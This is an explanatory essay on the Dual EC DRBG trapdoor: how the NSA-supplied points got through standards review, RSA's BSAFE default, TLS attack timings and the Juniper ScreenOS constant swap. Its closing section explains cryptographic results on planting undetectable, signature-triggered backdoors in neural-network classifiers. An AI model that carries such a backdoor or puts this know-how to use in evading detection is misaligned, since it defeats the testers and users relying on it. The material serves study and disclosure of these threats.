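The algebra proves that a $d$ exists for the official points, as it does for any pair of points on this curve, even a randomly chosen pair. It also proves that whoever chose $Q$ could have known $d$, and that anyone who knows $d$ can predict the generator. Shumow and Ferguson claimed no more than this, and stated in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. Schneier, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007), added that the design was fragile even if nobody knew $d$, because solving a single discrete logarithm would expose everyone who used that curve's official points.

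We can only infer that the NSA kept $d$, but the inference is strong. Kelsey's slides trace the points to the designers at the NSA. In a 2004 email that Bernstein and colleagues reproduce, Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, told Kelsey that $Q$ was in essence a public key for some random private key. Johnson wrote that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating $Q$ openly and had forbidden him to discuss that idea in public. The private key is $e$, and anyone who knows it can calculate $d$. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness.

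Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. Schneier had also been puzzled in 2007 that anyone would plant such an obvious trapdoor in such a slow generator. George's account explains why the NSA wanted the generator approved, but not why it objected to an openly generated $Q$. That would have served the NSA's own users just as well, apart from the trouble of changing existing devices.

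Nobody has published $d$. If someone did, anyone could verify it in a fraction of a second by checking that $dQ = P$. The NSA has no comparable way to show that it never had $d$ or that it destroyed it. Schneier also raised the possibility that an NSA employee working alone could have produced the constants and kept $d$. The published points would look the same, and the agency might not know that the employee had it.

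## Why did standards review fail to stop Dual EC?

Reviewers found both of Dual EC's serious flaws before NIST published it, but the review process failed when it came to acting on them. Niels Ferguson raised the possible trapdoor with the responsible committee in 2005, and in the spring of 2006 three academics showed that the generator's output was more biased than its promoters had said.

### One draft, three standards

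The work began in 1998 in X9, an ANSI-accredited committee that writes standards for the financial industry. One of its working groups, X9F1, set out to draft a standard for random number generation, X9.82, and made little headway until 2003. NIST provided the editor, whose role, according to VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), was to include members' contributions as the group directed. (VCAT is the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an outside advisory board that looked into the affair for NIST with the help of seven experts.)

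John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, joined the project in 2003. Ten years later, he recalled that it had eventually become mainly a US government effort, with NIST and the NSA doing most of the work and some help from CSE, the NSA's Canadian counterpart. The NSA contributed Dual EC and a generator based on hash functions. NIST contributed two more conventional generators and concentrated on those, because that was what its staff knew about.

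Dual EC became an international standard before it became an American one. ISO had been preparing its own standard for random number generators, without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted in 2003 approved the draft. Most of the 150 or so comments asked for small corrections, but the US delegation objected to the entire document. It offered a 153-page replacement, an early version of X9.82 that included Dual EC and the NSA's elliptic-curve points. The delegation conceded that X9.82 was itself unfinished, but ISO accepted the proposal and published the resulting standard in 2005. In a leaked memo, the NSA called the effort to get Dual EC past the international group "a challenge in finesse", and Bernstein and colleagues presume that it was referring to this episode.

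ANSI, ISO and NIST all worked from much the same text when they adopted Dual EC, so their approvals were not three independent reviews.

Few outsiders could read that text. X9 didn't make its drafts public, and ANSI charges for finished standards. NIST got special permission to post the June 2004 draft before a public workshop that July, and took it down afterwards. Several NSA employees attended the workshop, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC. In his slides, Johnson justified its slowness by promising "increased assurance". None of the workshop documents named a designer.

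NIST's own staff could not check the promise. In an internal draft on choosing between the generators, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence, asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could look the passage over, and admitted a page later that he was "blowing smoke".

On 27 October 2004, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where $Q$ came from. Johnson replied within half an hour, likening $Q$ to a public key and mentioning that the NSA had vetoed choosing it openly. Anyone who knew about the trapdoor would have recognized this as nearly a description of it. Kelsey forwarded the reply to a colleague at NIST but, as he wrote in 2014, didn't see why it mattered.

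Two other participants, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, did understand that a backdoor was possible. They worked for Certicom, a Canadian company with patents on elliptic-curve techniques, and in January 2005 Certicom filed a patent application based on their work. The application explained how to recover the generator's state, how law enforcement might use this to recover keys, and how to prevent it by deriving $Q$ from a hash. Bernstein and colleagues found no sign that the two told the committee. Brown said years later that he had tried to make the possibility known, "at first quietly", and had expected the later publicity to make X9F1 and NIST withdraw the default points. The patent office sent the application to the US Defense Department in spring 2005 for a secrecy check, and the department cleared it. It became public in July 2006, a month after NIST published its standard.

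So Ferguson was the one who told X9 about the trapdoor, about two years before the Microsoft talk that made it widely known. According to Kelsey's later summary, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to pass validation. It added that letting other users generate their own points would be reasonable.

### Adoption, and six more years

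Meanwhile, NIST had started turning the X9 text into its own standard. It published a draft on 16 December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February 2006. Kristian Gjøsteen's paper on the bias arrived in March. He argued that such flaws were unacceptable in a generator whose only selling point was its mathematical foundation. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko described a stronger attack in May.

Both papers were late, but NIST wasn't strict about its deadline. It acted on comments received on 3 February and 31 March, the second set from Johnson, and was still editing in May. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the seven experts, thinks the bias alone should have disqualified Dual EC, because a random number generator that fails statistical tests isn't doing its basic job. The NSA said there was no need to drop more bits, and NIST accepted that. NIST published the standard in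 June 2006 with the bias intact, and the trapdoor still took little computation to use.

After Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007, X9F1 discussed the matter again and changed nothing. In November, Schneier told *Wired* readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it was keeping the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. This was a weak argument, because anyone using the numbers to read other people's traffic would take care to leave no evidence. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer and another of the seven, calls the reply evasive and thinks NIST should have investigated who generated the points and told the public. Kelsey, at least, had known since 2004 that the NSA was involved.

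The first stories based on the leaked documents appeared on 5 September 2013. By 10 September, NIST had issued a bulletin strongly advising against using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. In April 2014 it removed Dual EC from the revised draft and told users to switch to one of the other three generators as quickly as possible. By then, more than 50 validated products contained Dual EC.

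The mathematics had hardly changed since 2007. What had changed was NIST's opinion of the NSA.

### An option that nobody used

In 2005, the committee responded to the trapdoor by adding the appendix on making replacement points. Kelsey conceded in his 2013 slides that the obvious choice was instead to generate new points openly and make them the default. But at least one vendor had already built in the original points. NIST also told the visiting experts that the Defense Department was using the algorithm as it stood, and that a backdoor had seemed unlikely.

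The appendix formally allowed cautious users to choose points other than the printed ones, but the standard didn't explain why anybody might want to. It recommended the printed points as a way "to avoid using potentially weak points", although the printed points were the ones under suspicion.

Validation made the option of generating one's own points nearly useless. US government agencies have to follow NIST's standards, so a company that wants to sell them security products has a strong reason to get those products validated. The standard required applications that needed validation to use the printed points, and the laboratories' test instructions covered no others. A vendor that generated its own points to protect customers from the possible trapdoor therefore could not easily get its product validated.

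This may have been an oversight. Bernstein and colleagues found that the rule was already in the June 2004 draft, written before the committee had discussed the trapdoor, and nobody changed it when the alternative was added. Still, the subject had come up, because the NSA had told the committee that it wanted to keep its points because of validation.

NIST told the review that it knew of nobody who had asked to validate other points. Preneel notes that such a request would have gone to a private laboratory, which might not have told NIST, so there may have been requests NIST never heard about. But probably few vendors tried, because they would have faced extra delay and ended up with a slightly different status.

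The NSA argued that keeping the original points would protect existing investment. Preneel thinks this argument is very weak. Two computers have to use the same encryption method to communicate, but each can generate its random numbers however it likes. NIST could have let old devices keep the NSA's points and given everyone else new ones without stopping anything from working.

### Asking the wrong question

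During the review, a member of NIST's staff told the experts that NIST had asked whether Dual EC had a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether a standard ought to contain anything that could have one. Felten made this point the centre of his assessment.

A committee deciding whether a design contains a trapdoor has to judge the people who made it. In *how could ECC params be subverted & other*, an email to a cryptography mailing list a few days after the leaks, Kelsey (2013) wrote that he hadn't believed the people he worked with were trying to slip in something weak. Dual EC seemed to him a strange place for a backdoor because it was "insanely slow" and unlikely to see much use. He had also assumed that another part of the federal government might make mistakes but would not deliberately sabotage a standard.

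These are reasonable things to think about colleagues. Kelsey also wrote that the designers seemed to have generated their parameters randomly without worrying about proving it. That is harder to reconcile with Johnson's email, according to which the NSA had considered a public method and rejected it. But nobody seems to have connected the email with the trapdoor at the time.

Whether there could be a trapdoor is a question about the design, and the committee had the answer in 2005. It could have answered without accusing anyone of anything. Let $p$ be the probability that somebody holds the secret number, $H$ the harm if they do, and $c$ the cost of replacing the points. Then keeping the points makes sense only if

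$$pH < c.$$

NIST focused on how likely it was that the NSA had planted a backdoor, which it had no good way to estimate. Replacing the NSA's point $Q$ would have taken only a short public calculation, since old devices could have kept the old points. A backdoor would compromise the security of everyone who relied on the generator, so even a committee that was 99% sure of the NSA's honesty should have replaced $Q$.

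Felten goes further and says that keeping the points would have been a mistake even if NIST had known there was no trapdoor. Standards are useful when people adopt them, and people don't adopt standards they distrust. Many cryptographers had looked at the public evidence and decided to avoid Dual EC. Dropping it altogether would also have done little harm, because the standard already contained three faster generators.

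Felten suggests several ways NIST could have kept Dual EC safely. One was to choose new points in a public "ceremony." He prefers passing the output through a one-way function before releasing it, so that nobody could work back from the output to a point on the curve. Verifiably random points protect users as long as their software actually contains those points. The one-way function would also have protected users if a software vendor, or a malicious insider at the vendor, had secretly substituted their own points.

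Taken literally, though, his question would exclude a great deal. NIST's standard for digital signatures recommends 15 elliptic curves that the NSA generated. The NSA derived some of them from seeds with a public hash function. NIST has checked the calculation, but nobody has explained how the NSA chose the seeds. Trying many seeds would not have helped a dishonest designer rig $Q$, but it might have helped rig a whole curve if the designer knew of some rare weakness that other mathematicians had missed. If one curve in a million had the weakness, the NSA would have needed about a million attempts to find one.

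No one has found such a weakness, and Preneel reports that most experts believe the curves are sound. An outsider has to assume more to suspect the curves than to suspect Dual EC, because a trapdoor in the curves requires secret mathematics, while the one in Dual EC requires only that the designer wrote down a number. Felten still recommended generating new curves in public, again because doing so would be easy. His test seems to work best as a matter of degree, with the burden on the designer rising as the trapdoor becomes more plausible and the remedy easier.

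### Why nobody acted on the warnings

NIST carried out its own post-mortem and presented it to the experts. In a January 2015 talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey lists the four causes NIST identified. NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves. The editing committee was insular and ignored or played down outside feedback. Dual EC had a champion on the committee, and members wanted existing implementations to comply with the standard. The records were also poor.

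NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves, and its staff were dividing their time among many projects. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption and one of the seven, counted only a handful of cryptographers there and suggested a team of about 40. But the lack of expertise is a better explanation for failing to find the trapdoor than for keeping Dual EC after somebody had explained it. The explanation fits on a few slides, and NIST understood the remedy well enough to put it in an appendix. NIST lacked the confidence to overrule an agency that knew far more about the subject, and Felten concluded that it "failed to exercise independent judgment".

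It was easy for the committee to defer because standards groups work by compromise. Felten observes that they will often accept a proposal that has one strong-willed backer and "seems harmless". This does little damage in most standards, because people who don't want an option can ignore it. But in security, an option that hardly anyone wants can still become the default in a product, as Dual EC did in a widely used software library.

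Unlike X9, NIST is supposed to take advice and then decide for itself. In this case it adopted parts of the X9 text without a full review, according to Steve Lipner, who ran software security at Microsoft and was also among the seven. X9's slow pace made things worse because companies began building products from the drafts, and those products became a reason not to change the text. A doubtful proposal could therefore become harder to remove the longer it stayed in the draft.

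The standard's author list hid the conflict of interest. Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) points out that the official authors were Elaine Barker and Kelsey, both from NIST. The NSA's co-authors appeared only in the acknowledgements. NIST told the experts that it didn't always name individual contributors because clearing their names through the NSA's pre-publication review took too long. Someone who read the standard in 2006 could not easily tell that an agency with a motive to weaken the generator had supplied it. Ellen Richey, then chief risk officer at Visa, thinks the people who evaluated Dual EC's flaws would probably have been tougher if they had been following set procedures for conflicts of interest.

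Poor record-keeping let objections go unresolved. People raised the problems with Dual EC several times, and the committee discussed them, but nobody kept a list of which ones were still open. In 2013 NIST had trouble establishing what it had decided and why. Lipner recommended the kind of bug-tracking system that large software projects use, where an issue stays open until somebody closes it and gives a reason.

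The closed drafts probably mattered less than the other causes. They kept academics out of the early work, and more readers might have meant more pressure. But Dual EC had been public for seven years when NIST dropped it, and the trapdoor had been publicly known for six.

### Mistake or manipulation?

The reviewers were mostly kind to NIST. VCAT concluded that the agency had reconstructed events in good faith and as thoroughly as its records and the available time allowed. Felten believed NIST had honestly thought there was no trapdoor. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, found the staff "probably overly hard on themselves". Preneel was harsher, calling NIST negligent and saying he didn't have enough information to decide whether it had also been complicit.

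His caution is fair, given how the review worked. The experts held their first meeting by telephone at the end of April 2014, and most had submitted their reports by the end of June. They relied mainly on NIST's briefings. NIST's correspondence with the NSA needed the NSA's clearance, and nobody from the NSA attended the main meeting. So the finding of good faith rests largely on how candid NIST's staff seemed to people who questioned them for a day, rather than on a search of the files.

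Opinions about the NSA varied more. Rivest thought that the standard "almost certainly" contained a backdoor for the agency's use, and Felten thought a trapdoor was highly likely. Lipner saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately tried to undermine the algorithm.

In Richard George's benign account from 2014, the NSA wanted Dual EC for its own use, and he recalled telling the standards-writers that they could let anybody else put in any parameters they liked. This matches what Kelsey remembers the NSA telling X9. But the validation rule took most of that freedom away from vendors, and Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the rule.

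Bernstein and colleagues think that the NSA attacked the whole system by which random number generators reach users. On their account, it designed a generator with a trapdoor, promoted it as more secure than the alternatives, got it into the standards, had the standards changed so that the trapdoor worked better, and paid for its use in products. Each step has an innocent explanation, but it is unlikely that all of them were innocent. There is also direct evidence of a programme in a leaked description of the NSA's "SIGINT Enabling" project (SIGINT is signals intelligence), which lists influencing standards for commercial encryption among its aims.

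The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Emails and slides from NIST's files show that the NSA supplied the points, blocked an open alternative and asked NIST to keep what it had. The link between the ISO episode and the "finesse" memo is a good guess, and so is the motive for the extra step of March 2007. The link between the leaks and Dual EC also took a few days to establish. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) notes that the *New York Times* did not name the algorithm in its first article, although the description left little doubt about which one it was.

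A deliberate trapdoor seems much more likely than not, and NIST's complicity seems unlikely. Kelsey's 2015 slides list "insider attacks on standards bodies" as a threat to prepare for. The phrase fits because NSA staff were members of the committee and NIST was legally required to consult their agency.

### What NIST changed

NIST set out its reforms in NIST IR 7977. The first draft, from February 2014, consisted mostly of principles such as openness and integrity. Richey complained that a reader could not tell from it that anything had gone wrong. The second draft, from January 2015, was more specific. NIST released the final version on 31 March 2016.

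In a February 2015 response to VCAT, NIST said that every standard would now go through a seven-step life cycle, from identifying a need to regular review and eventual retirement. NIST would publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It would prefer open competitions where experts had not yet agreed on the best approach, and would ask designers for security proofs where they existed. It put another $6 million into cryptography and related work, and began to revise its formal agreement with the NSA. According to Kelsey's talk, NSA co-authors would also now be named as authors, and any algorithm from the NSA would need public analysis before NIST considered it.

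Several of these changes would have made Dual EC harder to standardize. A reader in 2006 would have seen the NSA's name on the cover and, in the published comments, its request to keep the points. NIST would have answered Gjøsteen's paper. But the new right of appeal covers only whether NIST followed its procedures, not the quality of the standard. Someone who objected to $Q$ could have appealed if NIST had ignored the objection, but not if NIST had considered it and decided to trust the NSA, which is roughly what happened.

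Kelsey said on one of his slides that the reforms might help stop another Dual EC, "but mostly they're not enough". He put more hope in a change of culture at NIST, more independent expertise and very different dealings with the NSA, which he said had already begun. He also wanted people to recognise that well-funded attackers were targeting standards. Events after 2007 support his view. By then the objection was public, specific and correct, but NIST answered it in writing and kept the algorithm.

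NIST recovered its standing surprisingly fast. Kostyuk and Landau found that it was still largely trusted as a source of international cryptographic standards, and that no credible rival had appeared nearly a decade later. To explain the recovery, they point to some fifteen years of earlier cooperation between NIST and academic cryptographers. But without a rival, it is hard to tell whether people keep using NIST's standards because they trust NIST or because they have no credible alternative.

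The 2016 procedures, IR 7977, still seem to be in force. In May 2026, their release was still the newest item on NIST's project page, *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. NIST now routinely conducts reviews in public. In December 2024, a NIST review board began reviewing three guidelines on how two parties agree on keys. After receiving public comments, NIST proposed in 2025 to update one guideline, reaffirm another and revise the third. It asked for comments on that proposal too, and promised to post them with the commenters' names. In April 2026, *Call for comments* (Silberg, 2026) notified an open mailing list of a new draft on generating keys. NIST is also running a public contest for digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers, and picked nine candidates for the third round after 18 months of evaluation.

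The record of the Dual EC affair is also public. In response to freedom-of-information requests, NIST posted more than 200 megabytes of emails, presentations and meeting notes on its website.

NIST still follows one of the practices that the experts criticised in 2014. Felten and others objected to NIST standards that refer readers to a private body's document for the actual method, because outsiders may have to pay to check it for flaws. Their example was a guideline on encrypting storage devices, which relies on a standard from the engineers' association IEEE. NIST revised the guideline in 2026, and it now refers to the 2025 edition of the IEEE standard.

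## What happened once Dual EC was in products?

More than 50 validated products still contained Dual EC when NIST dropped it. Academic cryptographers had mistakenly thought it was "dead and gone" by the end of 2007, as Bernstein and colleagues put it. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* puts the number of certified implementations in the hundreds, presumably because one product can contain several.

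Dual EC probably did little harm in most of these products. Vendors typically offered all four of NIST's generators and made one the default, which most programmers use. Microsoft and Cisco chose defaults other than Dual EC, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). The makers of OpenSSL, a free library that millions of websites use, added Dual EC because a sponsor asked for it. Steve Marquess, a manager on the project, later wrote that he hadn't expected anyone to be "stupid enough to actually use it".

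### The default in BSAFE

RSA Security made Dual EC the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default. The story relied on two unnamed sources familiar with the contract.

The sum was small for RSA but large for the division that made BSAFE, whose tools had brought in $27.5 million in 2005. Former employees told Reuters that the deal raised no alarm because business managers had handled it. By then, the laboratory that used to work closely on BSAFE had almost disappeared.

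RSA "categorically" denied that it had made a secret contract to use a generator it knew to be flawed. It didn't deny taking the money, and said that it never discusses its dealings with customers. RSA said it chose the default in 2004, when people trusted the NSA to strengthen encryption, and that customers could always switch to another generator. When doubts arose in 2007, it said, it relied on NIST to resolve them. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reprinted RSA's account with a commentary.

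RSA was probably telling the truth about what it knew in 2004, since nobody had publicly described the trapdoor yet. Several former employees also said that government officials had misled the company. Its conduct after 2007 is harder to defend. The Princeton commentary notes that NIST never recommended any generator as the default, so deferring to NIST might explain why RSA kept Dual EC as an option, but not why it remained the default. Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, said in 2014 that BSAFE's market was increasingly limited to federal agencies and their suppliers, and that the default had helped to meet government certification requirements. But the standard's three other generators were also approved, and they ran much faster.

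The approvals were also somewhat circular. RSA adopted Dual EC before NIST did, and an official told Reuters that the NSA then cited the generator's early use inside the government to win NIST's approval. RSA later relied on NIST's judgement, although NIST did not independently know how the NSA had produced $Q$.

### Breaking real connections

In April 2014, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues generated their own Dual EC parameters and showed that the attack worked in real life, in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*. A month later Richard George, the former NSA technical director, said that he had challenged critics to do this and that nobody had done it yet.

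The study covered four libraries that offered Dual EC for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic: the C and Java versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and the validated version of OpenSSL. The researchers didn't know the secret $d$ for the official points, so they replaced those points in each library with their own, whose $d$ they knew. They had to repair OpenSSL first because its self-test failed whenever anyone switched Dual EC on, which meant this version had passed validation with a generator that couldn't run.

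The researchers then measured how long a cluster of 16 processors would need, at worst, to recover the generator's state from a TLS connection and break its encryption.

| Library | What the attacker has | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, repaired | All the additional input | 0.02 |
| BSAFE for C | One connection | 0.04 |
| SChannel | An earlier connection to the same server | 63 |
| BSAFE for Java | One connection | 64 |
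| OpenSSL, repaired | All the additional input except the clock's microseconds | 83 |
| SChannel | One connection only | 183 |

The times vary mainly because the libraries reveal different amounts of the generator's output. If $m$ of the 32 bytes of an $x$-coordinate are missing, the attacker has to try about

$$2^{8m-1}$$

candidates, or about 33,000 for the two bytes that Dual EC always drops. BSAFE for Java sent only 28 bytes in a row, so four were missing and there were about two billion. The C version saved unused bytes for the next request, and as a result two public values joined up into a longer run. SChannel altered part of one public value before sending it. OpenSSL mixed in the time, a counter and the process number, and each further bit that the attacker couldn't guess would double the work.

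These differences may all have been unrelated to the trapdoor. SChannel's programmers left out the extra step added in March 2007, apparently by accident. The omission made the attack slightly faster because SChannel used no additional input.

An attack time of three hours offers little protection, because an eavesdropper can record traffic and decrypt it later. Bernstein and colleagues also estimate that about 1,000 processors would finish most of these attacks within a minute. With some types of signature, the attacker could also recover the server's long-term signing key and impersonate the server. The experiments don't show that anyone carried out these attacks with the official points, and they apply only to connections that used Dual EC.

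One proposed change to TLS would have made the attacker's work easier. In 2008 Margaret Salter of the NSA co-wrote a proposal called Extended Random, which let both sides send longer public random values. The Defense Department had asked for it, saying that these values should be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that would justify the extra length. With Dual EC, it would have reduced the number of missing bytes the attacker had to guess from four to two. The proposal never became a standard, and although BSAFE contained the feature, it was off in the version researchers studied. Checkoway and colleagues concluded that anyone planting a trapdoor in a generator would also want to influence such surrounding details, but they didn't try to establish whether the NSA had done so.

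### One constant in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, sold a line of firewalls called NetScreen. These also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt an organisation's traffic as it crosses the internet. Customers included major banks, telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department.

On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the devices' operating system. The code could let an attacker take control of a device or decrypt its VPN traffic. The US government was investigating by the next day, according to Reuters' *‘Rogue Code’ Found in Juniper Networks Software* (2015). Juniper gave few details, so outside researchers reverse-engineered the software.

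*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, compared dozens of ScreenOS versions going back nearly a decade. The team included several people from the TLS study and also published a shorter account, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*. Someone had exposed the VPN traffic with a tiny change, replacing the $x$-coordinate of $Q$ and the stored answer that the generator's self-test expected.

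This worked because Juniper had added Dual EC to ScreenOS four years earlier, in October 2008, more than a year after the Microsoft talk. As precautions, Juniper used its own $Q$ instead of the NSA's and meant to pass the output through a second, conventional generator before anything else used it. The second generator would have hidden the raw output that the trapdoor requires.

The second generator never ran in the default configuration. It was supposed to produce its output in a loop, with a counter to show when it had produced enough. But another part of the program set the same counter to its final value just before the loop began, so the loop ended immediately and the raw Dual EC output went out instead. Several experienced researchers read this routine, knowing that it probably contained a bug, and missed it until Willem Pinckaers found it. The laboratory that validated ScreenOS missed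 it as well, and certified the product on the strength of a generator that it never used. (This is presumably how Juniper could get validation without the NSA's points.)

The same release lengthened the nonces that devices sent during VPN setup from 20 bytes to 32. By the formula above, a 20-byte nonce would have left an attacker with about $2^{95}$ candidates, too many to search, but a 32-byte nonce contained a complete block of Dual EC output. ScreenOS also began generating nonces in advance, so a device often generated a connection's public nonce before its secret key. An eavesdropper could then work forwards from the nonce to the key without seeing any other traffic.

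The researchers know of no cryptographic benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes, but they couldn't determine from the software alone why the changes appeared together.

Juniper's own $Q$ protected customers only if nobody knew the corresponding $d$, and Juniper has never explained how it generated the point. In 2012, somebody replaced that $Q$ with another. The ability to read the traffic then passed from anyone who knew Juniper's $d$ to anyone who knew the new one. The output still looked random, so neither customers nor Juniper could have detected the change by testing the output.

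In October 2013, after the leaks, Juniper assured customers that its own points and the second generator made ScreenOS safe. By then the software contained the intruder's point $Q$, and the second generator had been idle for five years. When Juniper found the intruder's $Q$ in 2015, it first restored its own. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

To check their analysis, the researchers bought a NetScreen device and installed a $Q$ whose secret they knew. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one using only a recording of that connection. Some configurations were not vulnerable because the key also depended on a strong password, which the attacker would have needed too.

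### Who changed it?

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) attributed the intrusions to what it believed was a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", but did not name the foreign state. The attackers had gained access to the source code and changed it in a way that bypassed the company's integrity checks.

Two unnamed people told Reuters in October 2020 that investigators had concluded the Chinese government was responsible. In 2021 Bloomberg named APT 5, a hacking group linked to that government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. According to Bloomberg, the hackers stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, then came back and altered it on the server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper noticed the 2012 break-in but took it for theft of trade secrets.

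That account is plausible, but neither Juniper nor the US government has confirmed it publicly. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations without conclusive evidence, and told Reuters that the NSA had created the backdoor in the first place. Bloomberg also dates a second backdoor, a secret master password, to 2014, but the researchers found it in software from April 2013. If the account is broadly right, the attackers were outsiders who had obtained an insider's access, and an employee with the same access could have made the same edit.

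It is also unclear who wanted Dual EC in ScreenOS. Juniper has said only that a customer required it. In a 2021 letter to the NSA, published by the Office of Rep. Stephen F. Lynch, members of Congress complained that the company wouldn't name the customer. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that it was the Defense Department, which had made some future contracts conditional on Dual EC. They said Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor and that some were concerned. The department declined to discuss the matter.

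Juniper told Wyden that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That may be true of the break-in itself, but once the intruders were inside, Dual EC determined how much they could do by changing a single constant.

### "Nobody but us"

The NSA's term for access that only it can use is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Buchanan, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, explains that access can count as NOBUS even if adversaries know a good deal about American capabilities, as long as they can't match them. The advantage might come from access to important cables, from American companies' data, or from the NSA's mathematicians and supercomputers. Like a SETUP, NOBUS appeals to a state because its own users stay protected from everyone else.

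Dual EC seems to fit the description very well, since using the trapdoor without $d$ requires solving a discrete logarithm. The Juniper intruders avoided that problem by replacing the point $Q$ in Juniper's code with one whose $d$ they presumably knew, which gave them exclusive access of their own.

The Juniper researchers see the ScreenOS attack as a lesson for systems that give the authorities access to encrypted data. The intruder took over an existing access mechanism by changing a constant, whereas critics of such systems had mostly worried that someone would steal the keys. Adding such a mechanism to a program without one would normally require much larger changes, which reviewers would be more likely to notice.

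The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether anyone held the $d$ for Juniper's original point, so perhaps nobody could exploit the generator until the intruders replaced that point. The master password didn't depend on Dual EC, yet it also went unnoticed for more than two and a half years, until the same review found it. But anyone who discovered the password could use it, and logging in left a record unless the intruder erased it. The altered $Q$ let the intruders read traffic without touching the device, and nobody else could use it.

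A post on the national-security site Lawfare offers a reasonable defense of NOBUS, arguing that such failures show only that particular schemes were flawed. On this view, the real technical question is how long a given system can keep access exclusive.

In Juniper's case, exclusive access lasted at most four years, from the October 2008 release to the substitution in 2012. Juniper took another three years to discover the substitution, and the US government was among the users of the compromised product throughout that time. An estimate of how long access will stay exclusive is therefore of little use unless somebody can tell when that exclusivity has ended.

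The NSA seems to have accepted part of this point. Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that the agency must now weigh the possible fallout before seeking a backdoor, and arrange for some kind of warning if adversaries discover and manipulate the backdoor. The agency declined to describe its rules. In 2018 it told Wyden's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report, but it later said it couldn't find the report. For ScreenOS, a simple warning system could have been to compare the $Q$ in each new release with the one before.

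## Can a backdoor in a neural network be proved undetectable?

Researchers have proved that, if certain widely believed cryptographic assumptions are true, a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor in some kinds of neural network so that no efficient test would reliably distinguish them from honestly trained ones, even with access to every weight. By contrast, anyone who compared two releases of Juniper's software could have seen that $Q$ had changed, and anyone who studied the Dual EC standard could have worked out that a trapdoor was possible. The networks in these proofs are far simpler than a frontier language model. Other proofs show that users can sometimes catch a trigger in use, or remove a backdoor without ever finding out whether it was there.

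### What "undetectable" means

Training uses random numbers, for instance to set the initial weights, so training the same network twice on the same data generally produces different files. A tester therefore has no correct file to compare with a suspect one, and can only ask whether honest training might have produced it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an undetectable backdoor on this question.

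Imagine that a referee trains a model either honestly or with a backdoor and gives it to a tester, who may flag it as suspicious. The tester's advantage is

$$\text{advantage} = \big|\Pr[\text{flags a backdoored model}] - \Pr[\text{flags an honest model}]\big|.$$

A test's advantage is the score from Bellare and colleagues' guessing games, written differently. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every test that runs in feasible time has an advantage close to zero, where "feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It is statistically undetectable if even a test with unlimited time has only a tiny advantage. Either definition can apply to a black-box tester or to a white-box tester, who sees all the weights.

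If no test has an advantage above 0.001, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean models will catch at most 1.1% of backdoored ones. A stricter detector could catch more backdoored models, but it would flag clean ones almost as often.

### The 2022 results

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company called "Snoogle" to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on data it has kept back. But Snoogle has a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. Snoogle can sell these alterations to applicants. Anyone who learned of the "Bluebird" trigger could type it, but here each application needs its own alteration, which only someone with the key can work out.

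The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, can be given a backdoor that black-box testers can't detect. It assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The model can recognise a valid trigger, but only the key holder can produce one, as with a signature. Even a tester who can query both the original model and the backdoored one has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make a new one, and the backdoor can survive further training by the customer.

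Like Young and Yung's padlock without a key, the model contains the part that checks signatures but not the key needed to make them. A tester who opens the model may well find that part, which Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, describe as easy to discover from the weights.

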